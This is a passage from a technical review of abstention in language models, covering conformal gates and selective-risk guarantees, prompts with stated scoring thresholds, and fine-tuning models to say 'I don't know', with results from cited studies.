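The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 19 calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this. If we also knew the new question's answer, we could pick the lowest cutoff that releases at most two wrong answers among all 20. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that its answer is one of those released errors is at most 10 percent. The cutoff from the table is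 at least as strict as this one because it allows for an error on the new question. The real gate therefore also has at most a 10 percent chance of releasing a wrong answer.

That 10 percent is a share of all questions, including the ones the gate declines. In the example, the gate releases 8 of 19 drafts, or 42 percent. If 10 percent of all questions receive a wrong answer, almost 24 percent of the released answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. An operator who happens to draw 19 easy questions will set the cutoff too low, and this is offset in the average only by other operators who draw hard questions.

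Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with Google's Gemini Pro and a target of 10 percent. They used a finer version of the agreement score, which estimates the expected number of matches. With ten calibration questions, the conformal gate gave wrong answers to 8.9 percent of test questions on average, compared with 12.8 percent for a simpler rule without the added 1s. With 800 calibration questions, the gate gave wrong answers to 7.1 percent and declined 65 percent. About 20 percent of the answers it released were therefore wrong, twice what a reader might expect from the target.

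The plain count of matching samples did worse, and with 300 or more calibration questions the gate declined everything. Even unanimous samples were apparently wrong too often to meet the target, and the only stricter cutoff was to release nothing. Conformal abstention can limit the damage from mistakes that a model repeats across samples, but only by also withholding correct answers with the same level of agreement.

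### Guarantees about released answers

A user who receives an answer wants to know the selective risk, but the conformal argument does not directly apply to it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard result requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff gets stricter. The number of wrong answers released meets this condition, but selective risk can rise. In the example, moving the cutoff from 4 to 5 removes three right answers and no wrong ones, so selective risk rises from 12.5 to 20 percent. The paper's alternative controls selective risk only in the limit of a large calibration set.

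*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also targets selective risk. It derives a lower limit on the accuracy of released answers from the share of right answers that the gate keeps, the share of all answers that it releases, and the model's overall accuracy. However, the formula uses accuracy measured on the calibration set in place of the true overall accuracy. If the model happens to score higher on that set than it does in general, the calculated limit will be too high, so the result is better treated as an estimate than as a strict guarantee.

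*COIN* (2025) takes a firmer approach by calculating an upper confidence bound on selective risk from the errors among the released calibration answers. It accepts a cutoff only if this bound is below the target. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, such as 99 percent, over the choice of calibration set.

Such guarantees need enough released answers. If the true selective risk were 10 percent, a gate that released 44 answers would still have a 0.9^44 chance, just under 1 percent, of getting them all right. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for a gate that tries ten cutoffs and accepts a 10 percent chance of failure overall, which leaves 1 percent for each cutoff. Certifying selective risks of 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent then takes at least 44, 29, 21 and 13 released answers. By the same formula, a 5 percent target takes 90. These minimums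 assume that every released answer is correct. If the gate releases one draft in five, getting 44 released answers requires about 220 labelled questions.

More labels cannot help if the model is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of questions that any gate must decline to meet a target α for selective risk, when the model would get a share μ wrong by answering everything:

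minimum abstention = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The limit follows from assuming that the gate's score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Such a gate withholds only wrong answers, and stops when wrong answers make up a share α of those it releases. Kotte's models got 44 percent of TriviaQA questions and 80 percent of NQ-Open questions wrong on average. With a 10 percent target, a perfect gate would have to decline 38 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 78 percent of the NQ-Open questions. Real scores rank answers less well, and almost none of the gates for question answering could be certified at this target. Calculating μ first can keep an operator from collecting labels for a target that leaves hardly any answers.

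Even when a limit on selective risk holds overall, the risk for particular kinds of question can exceed it. Wagner therefore set separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions, and checked both on data not used to train the scores or choose the cutoffs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a gate with two scores met both limits while releasing 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 31 percent for a gate with a single confidence score.

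### When the questions change

The main weakness of gates is that the same score can correspond to a different chance of being right when users' questions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a model is right on half of the calibration questions, and 80 percent of its drafts with a certain score are right. The gate is therefore set to treat that score as an 80 percent chance of being right. Users then ask harder questions, on which the model is right only 20 percent of the time, so the overall odds of a right draft fall from 1:1 to 1:4. If the score still responds to right and wrong drafts as before, the odds at that score also fall to a quarter of what they were, from 4:1 to 1:1. The true chance of being right is now 50 percent, but the gate still uses 80 percent.

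*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared ways of deciding which answers to release. It trained BERT, an early Google language model, to find answers in supplied passages, then tested it on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from another dataset. BERT was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. Ranking answers by BERT's own probabilities let it answer 48 percent of the questions with 80 percent accuracy. A separate classifier, trained on a few features such as the answer's length and BERT's top five probabilities, raised that share to 56 percent, or to 54 percent when its training data left out questions from a third dataset. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75 percent.

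Those figures describe how well each score ranked the answers, because the researchers read coverage from the curve at the desired accuracy. An operator has to fix the cutoff in advance, which is harder. Terven and colleagues fitted their gates on TriviaQA and used them unchanged on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35 percent of the released answers should be wrong on average. Both gates met this limit comfortably on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open 63 percent of the answers released by the P(True) gate were wrong, as were 46 percent of those released by the selector. Both gates' probabilities were too high for the new questions.

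In 16 tests, Kotte set a cutoff on one dataset and applied it to another, for example from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. The error rate among released outputs (selective risk) exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 tests. A method that adjusts the cutoff after each observed error also missed the target in 14. The new datasets were difficult, with 40 to 84 percent of all outputs wrong, and most of the tests involved finding names in text rather than answering questions.

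A cutoff can miss its error target when it is used on harder questions than those it was set on. *SCOPE* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two replies is better. Cutoffs set on an easy benchmark led to error rates of up to 20 percent on harder ones, against a target of 10 percent. Cutoffs set on the harder benchmarks led to error rates of 3.5 to 6.7 percent on the easy one, so they withheld more judgements than necessary. Between benchmarks of similar difficulty, error rates stayed within the target.

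Other results are more encouraging. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set cutoffs for long answers on one dataset, LongFact, and found that error rates stayed roughly on target when it applied them to another, FactScore. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its guarantee no longer holds if the questions change, but its confidence estimates still beat raw token probabilities when the researchers changed the language of the questions. A gate may well keep working on new questions, but its operator has to check some of the answers to find out.

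### Labels and refitting

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. Terven and colleagues used 500 to fit the two constants in the logistic formula and 8,000 to train the selector. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measures how many a certified gate needs when it moves to a new kind of question. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice science questions and a 10 percent target for selective risk. With 25 labelled questions from the new dataset, the gate could release no answers. It released answers to 28 percent of the questions with 50 labels, 56 percent with 100 and 70 percent with 500.

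The labels must also be accurate. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the labels at random, coverage for another model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 85 to 57 percent. Reversing 10 percent reduced it to 8.5 percent. Most of this model's answers were right, so most of the reversals marked right answers as wrong, which made the gate more cautious. A grader that accepted wrong answers would make the gate less cautious and let it exceed its target.

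Comparison with an answer key more often rejects correct answers. In a partial review by Terven and colleagues, 40 of 150 sampled responses had been wrongly rejected. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so this is not an overall error rate. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their graders by hand, they found that a word-overlap rule made no mistakes on 100 TriviaQA answers but 13 on 100 scheduling-puzzle answers, which were often longer.

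An operator has to refit the gate whenever a change alters what its scores mean, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a cutoff for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. Selective risk rose to 20.3 percent, twice the target. Refitting on answers to the new prompt lowered it to 6.7 percent, but coverage fell from 67 to 36 percent. A more formal wording of the prompt needed no correction. An operator could not have predicted this difference from the prompts alone, so it is safer to test the gate after every change.

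Further training has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the trained model distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before. Salem and colleagues also recommend refitting after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

Changes in users' questions are harder to notice because the operator does not control them. Refitting on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, would miss a sudden change. Checking a sample of released answers can reveal that errors have increased, but Kotte proves that no gate can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary changes if it learns only from the answers it releases. Such a gate has to release some answers before it can detect a change, and those answers may be wrong. In Kotte's 16 tests, a gate that received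 feedback afterwards on whether every draft was right, including the withheld ones, never exceeded its target error rate. To get this feedback, an operator would have to pay people to check the withheld drafts.

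## Prompting a model to decline, and stated scoring rules

A gate needs a confidence score and a set of labelled questions. An operator who has neither can still put an instruction in the prompt. Such instructions come in three kinds, shown here in wording from Moon's experiments:

- **Permission to decline:** "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'."
- **A reply format that names abstention:** "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."
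- **A stated threshold or penalty:** "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", or the same rule in points, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer.

A prompt specifies how sure the model should be before it answers only if it states a threshold or penalty. If the prompt just permits the model to decline or sets a reply format, how sure the model must be depends on what it learned in training.

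### Permission to decline

*I-CALM* tested the effect of giving models permission to say "I don't know" on questions from PopQA. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess. GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97 to 29 percent and its selective risk from 53 to 22 percent, but its best guesses showed that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same permission, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 percent of the questions, while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2 percent. An operator therefore can't tell from the wording how cautious a particular model will become.

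### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric omits the rule. Under an open rubric, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when they lose points, so a cautious model no longer has to give up accuracy.

Their SimpleQA test of four frontier models used such rubrics, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompts expressed each penalty as credit for abstaining. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with the method in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. When the stated penalty was 0, declining could not help, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

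In the table, each pair of numbers gives the average score without and then with this two-answer check. The last two columns give scores without the check.

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
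| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

With no rule stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy. With the rule stated, it raised every model's score at all four penalties.

Stating the rule only partly explains why the check helped. The check also helped under a penalty of 1 that the models were not told about, so penalising errors would favour it even with a closed rubric. At a stated penalty of 0, the check never declines, and its small gain comes from the second attempt. The effect of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check, where a stated penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it never to abstain.

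With one exception, the models declined more often each time the threshold rose. Their negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 show that they still answered far too often. Gemini's −1.50 at a penalty of 9 means it answered at least a sixth of all the questions wrongly, despite an instruction to answer only when it was at least 90 percent likely to be right.

### Declining more without following the threshold

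A scoring rule both mentions abstention and sets a threshold, so a model that declines more after reading one may be reacting only to the mention. Moon points out that to follow a threshold, a model must have abstention as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

Moon tested these requirements on 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the threshold rule used Kalai and colleagues' wording. Moon asked 500 of the questions both with and without an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions declined and includes some larger models.

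| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

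At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in an answer stays fixed should not withhold it at a threshold of 0.5 but give it at 0.9. Without the line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and one did it on 40 percent. Random variation might explain some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

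A higher threshold did little to raise abstention, even where there was plenty of room for it to rise. One model already declined 93 percent of questions with the line, which left little room for more, but abstention did not rise without the line either. Four of the other models declined only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line, and a higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Small changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties produced 24 percent abstention, and two paraphrases of the threshold produced 35 and 10 percent. Letting the models say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55 percent. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the original rule reduced abstention to 9 percent. Since a length limit alone made the models decline less, the "I abstain" line probably works by giving them specific words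 for declining, although the experiment could not separate the effects of the line's two parts.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this with a prompt that gave a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", followed by the threshold rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain.

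At a supplied probability of 60, 70, 80 or 85 percent, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstains when t is 0.9. At 20, 40 or 95 percent, changing t should make no difference. Moon subtracted the effect of the threshold in the second group from its effect in the first, which gives 1 for perfect compliance and 0 for a model that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182.

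The test isolated the use of the threshold better for some models than for others. The OLMo 3 checkpoints' choices depended mainly on the supplied probability, so their low scores suggest that they failed to apply the threshold to it. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about equally on the supplied probability and on the model's own confidence in the answer, measured by P(True).

Larger models also handle the scoring arithmetic better when they don't have to answer a question at the same time. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6 to 42 percent of difficult science questions from GPQA. When the researchers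 replaced the questions with a pure gamble on four options under the same payoffs, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models could reason about expected value but failed to combine this reasoning with answering a question and judging their confidence. In one example, a model was 95 percent confident and faced a penalty of 8. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, but the model declined because the potential loss seemed too large.

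The researchers then split the task into three calls. The model first answered, then rated its confidence in the answer, then decided whether to submit it. The table gives average scores per question across the six models when a wrong answer lost 8 points.

| Prompt | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
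| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs helped a little, and listing the three steps in a single prompt helped no more. Separate calls helped much more, and the models were far more likely to calculate an expected value in them. Even so, the average GPQA score stayed well below 0, the score for always declining. When the penalty for errors was so small that even a random guess had a positive expected score, separate calls lowered scores because the models still declined some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline in such cases.

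### Larger penalties and larger rewards

If models took the size of a penalty into account, a very large one should make them decline almost everything. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a framework they call RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, penalties between 0 and 100 points for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. Each model also stated its confidence. Abstention hardly changed with the penalty, even at 100 points, where answering is worthwhile only above 99 percent confidence. Stated confidence did not change much either, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

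*I-CALM* also varied the payoff for declining. The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded on PopQA and the threshold that each set of payoffs implies.

| Right | Wrong | Declining | Implied threshold | Selective risk | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

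Increasing the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost no effect. The same increase in the reward for abstaining had a clear effect but did not produce the best policy. A model that earns 40 points for declining and at most 1 for answering should never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still released about two thirds of its correct answers.

This may seem to conflict with Moon's finding that raising the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, itself a reward for abstaining, did nothing. Moon suggests that a model may respond more to whether abstention earns a reward than to the reward's size. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from each multiple-choice question, so declining was always right. They stated penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points and varied the instruction about abstaining. Moon cites their result as further evidence that the instruction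 matters more than the size of the penalty.

Prompts can still help a model choose which questions to decline. The full *I-CALM* prompt combines payoffs, a request for a confidence score and five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The researchers measured how well a model chose by taking the share of wrong answers it withheld and subtracting the share of right answers it withheld. A model that declines at random scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 with the full prompt, 0.38 without the principles, 0.33 without the payoffs and 0.30 without the confidence request. Removing the confidence request also cut coverage from 56 to 25 percent.

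The researchers also compared the prompt with a cut-off on stated confidence that released the same share of answers. The prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama-3-8B (0.49 against 0.28), but slightly worse for GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48). So stating the payoffs can help even though the model does not treat them as a threshold. An operator who wants a specific level of risk has to try several prompts and measure the result of each.

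### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states its confidence but does not act on it, software can compare that confidence with the threshold and withhold answers that fall below it. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the confidence their models had already stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average utility rose from −0.537 to −0.087 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten models improved but stayed below 0. GPT-5-nano came closest mainly because its stated confidence averaged 51 percent, far below the thresholds of 91 percent or more, so the rule withheld most of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89 percent on average and was right much less often, so the rule released many of its errors.

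Moon instead used P(True) with isotonic recalibration, fitted on labelled questions from the same datasets as the test. The next table compares this gate with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Coverage, line | Coverage, gate | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, gate | Utility, line | Utility, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
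| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

With the line, the models released about the same share of answers at every threshold. Their accuracy of just over 80 percent was high enough for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but not 0.9. The gate's coverage necessarily fell as the threshold rose. It did clearly better at 0.5, where it released many more useful answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both systems scored within 0.01 of always declining.

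The gate's advantage also depended on having labels from questions like those it would be used on. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions are often more obscure, the gate answered 29 percent of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored below always declining and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When fitted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the gate was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. Terven and colleagues found the same weakness when they moved their gates from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. An operator with no labels for the users' own questions may do better with the crude "I abstain" line when errors are heavily penalized.

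### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule. In the training examples, each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions appeared with a stated threshold of 0.5, with a stated threshold of 0.9, with no rule, and with an instruction never to abstain. When a threshold was stated, the target reply was the model's own answer if that answer's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

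The trained model answered 31 percent of test questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, so it had learned to distinguish the two thresholds it saw in training. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, it should have answered more than at 0.5, but it answered only 17 percent. When Moon stated the rule as point penalties, the model answered 32 to 42 percent of questions and did not decline more often as the penalty grew.

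The learned tendency to decline was also fragile. At t = 0.75 the model answered 1 percent of questions, but it answered 93 to 94 percent when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The model had apparently learned to decline in response to a particular form of prompt.

A second version, trained with four thresholds instead of two, was more consistent. It answered 64 percent of questions at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75, and almost never reversed a decision. At 0.75, it still did no better than always declining, and the request for brevity again made it answer 93 percent of questions. Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state more accurate confidence, but two of three attempts produced a model that stated 29 percent confidence for nearly every answer.

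These results come from one model and one small training recipe. Moon repeated the two-threshold training on Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088, but that was a single run on 500 questions.

### Why frontier and small models may differ

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as the threshold rose, while the small models Moon tested did not. Size may partly explain the difference. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more strongly to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, against 0.037 for the 12 small checkpoints. But being able to apply the rule to a supplied probability was evidently not enough, since a higher threshold added only 3.4 points of abstention when Qwen had to judge its own answers.

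Reasoning before answering might also help, since a model could write out its confidence estimate and compare it with the threshold. Kalai and colleagues used reasoning models, and Wu and colleagues found that dividing the task can help, but the direct evidence is weaker. OLMo 3 Think, a small reasoning model, declined 35 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 38 percent at 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance in Moon's sample of 100 questions. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, OpenAI's o3-mini scored −1.69 without stated payoffs and −1.74 with them. Its score rose to −0.52 only when Wu and colleagues split the task into separate calls.

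Not all strong models respond to the stated stakes. The models in RiskEval, several of them from the same companies as Kalai and colleagues' four, abstained at about the same rate whatever the stakes. The type of question may matter. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of them without any instruction. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA contain many problems that require reasoning, which models may have learned to attempt regardless of the stakes.

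Large models that respond to a stated threshold can still apply it badly. Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to pick one of four options, rate their confidence and decline if it fell below a stated threshold. The models declined more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent. A random choice among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so GPT-4o should have declined none.

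### Users who state no threshold

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely state a threshold. They add that a closed test with suitable penalties for each question could measure whether a model recognises which errors are more serious. An open rubric can't measure this because it states the penalties. Wu and colleagues raise a similar point about medicine, where the risk usually appears in a description of the patient's health, and a person or the model has to turn that into a penalty.

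The objection limits what open rubrics can show, but they are still useful. A company that builds a medical or legal service can state a threshold in its instructions to the model, even if the users never do, and it needs to know whether the model will follow that threshold. A model that ignores an explicit 90 percent threshold also seems unlikely to work out a suitable one from a patient's history, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

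Moon's results strengthen the objection in one respect, because a request for a short answer, which users do make, removed nearly all of a trained model's caution. A good score on an open rubric with fixed wording is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will decline in ordinary conversation. Evaluators need to test both settings and include everyday requests about length and style.

### What an evaluator should report

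The abstention rate is the simplest result to report, but it depends on how replies are classified. Under the threshold rule without the "I abstain" line, 20 percent of the replies in Moon's main experiment counted as abstentions. More than a third of these did not say in the first sentence that they were abstaining, so a language model had to judge from their content that they gave no answer. For one reasoning model, the same grader counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a rule that searched for phrases such as "not sure" counted 1 percent. Evaluators should report how they classified replies and check a sample by hand.

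To measure how a model responds to the threshold, the evaluator must ask the same questions at several thresholds and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. The model should abstain more often as the threshold rises, and it should not answer any question that it declined at a lower threshold. Passing this test does not prove that the model follows the rule, because a model that declines every question also never switches from declining to answering.

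The third result concerns which questions the model declines. Moon ran the released OLMo 3 7B on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. At a penalty of 3, it scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the original test, but for a different reason. GPT-5 can answer about half of SimpleQA correctly when it has to guess, so it mainly needs to withhold more of its weak answers. OLMo declined 88 percent of its questions but still chose badly which ones to answer, since all 24 of its answers were wrong.

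Finding this out requires asking the model again for a best guess on every question it declined, as in *I-CALM*. The evaluator can then compare the model's choices with those of a confidence score that declines the same number of questions. In Moon's comparison, the 12 checkpoints withheld on average about 7 more right answers per 100 declined questions than P(True) would have, but the gap ranged from 19 more to 29 fewer across checkpoints. It also changed with the grader and with the treatment of answers that differed between prompts. Such a result is worth reporting only if it holds up under a second grader.

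## Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know"

A prompt can only draw on a model's existing tendencies to decline. A developer who can change the weights can train new ones by fine-tuning the model on questions it gets wrong, with "I don't know" as the reply. The developer has to find those questions by testing the model, because nobody can identify them from the weights.

### The recipe

1. Collect questions with reference answers, such as TriviaQA's, and have the model answer each one several times.
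2. Compare the answers with the reference and calculate the share that are right.
3. Label the question known if that share reaches a chosen cut-off, and unknown otherwise.
4. Write a target reply: a right answer for a known question, an abstention for an unknown one.
5. Fine-tune the model on these questions and replies.

Three early papers established the method, each with a different rule for labelling a question as known. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had the model answer each question once. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) took ten answers to each question and required at least one to be right. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also took ten but required all of them to be right.

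Suppose a model is asked ten times where Oasis played their first gig and gives the correct answer, the Boardwalk, three times. The methods in the three papers would turn this question into different training examples.

| Design | Label | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Depends on the single answer | The reference answer, then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
| Yang and colleagues, plain refusal | Known | "The Boardwalk" |
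| Yang and colleagues, stated confidence | Known | A statement of about 30% confidence, then "the Boardwalk" |
| Yang and colleagues, one example per sample | Both | Three examples with "the Boardwalk" and seven abstentions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unknown | "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge" |

The cut-off serves as a confidence threshold, but training fixes it in the weights. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right is worth giving only if the error penalty L is below 0.43. A cut-off of one in ten suits a penalty of about 0.11, and a cut-off of ten in ten is stricter than any finite penalty justifies.

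Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model gets a question right. If it is right 95 percent of the time, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues' rule would then label the question unknown. Yang and colleagues' rule labels a question known if at least one answer is right, so a question that the model gets right only 5 percent of the time has the same 40 percent chance of being labelled known.

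### The original results

Zhang, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights. They measured average precision, which rises when a model gets more answers right and when it ranks right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the largest model scored 68.9 out of 100 with their method and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the scores were nearly equal, at 94.4 and 94.0. A variant that labelled questions by how much ten answers disagreed, which required no answer key, did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons.

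Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, chosen so that the model got about half of them right. In the table, known questions are those the model got right before training. Unknown questions are those it got wrong before training and still did not get right afterwards.

| Training | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Accuracy on all questions |
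|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but a prompt permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Plain refusal | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence as a percentage | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One example per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

All four kinds of training made the model decline more unknown questions than the prompt did, and reduced its accuracy less. The accuracy figures slightly overstate the trained models' performance because they include correct answers in replies where the model also said it didn't know.

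Cheng and colleagues measured the share of TriviaQA questions that Llama 2 Chat 7B either answered correctly or declined when they were labelled "unknown". It rose from 66.9 percent with a prompt alone to 74.8 percent after fine-tuning. This measure favours caution because it gives full credit for declining a question that the model answers correctly nine times in ten.

### Why the labels belong to one model

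The labels record which questions one model could answer when it was tested. Cheng and colleagues showed the effect of learning from another model's labels by training Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B.

| Source of labels | Right answers | Wrong answers | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% |
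| Mistral | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% |

With Baichuan2's labels, Llama 2 gave less than a third as many right answers. Some of this loss occurred simply because the borrowed sets contained more abstentions, which taught the model to decline more often overall.

Further training makes a model's own "known" and "unknown" labels out of date. In their comparison of gates with trained abstention, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three models purely for accuracy, and the share of questions the models answered correctly rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. If a question that a model had learned to answer kept its old "unknown" label, that label would teach the model to withhold a correct answer. Fine-tuning can also damage stored facts, which makes some "known" labels wrong.

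Later training can also make a model less likely to decline when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of the Tülu models and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made them worse at abstaining. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching models policy refusal before abstention substantially reduced their general ability and number of correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. A developer therefore has to repeat the labelling after any substantial training and test abstention again at the end. Reinforcement learning avoids stored labels by scoring the model's current answers.

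### Over-abstention

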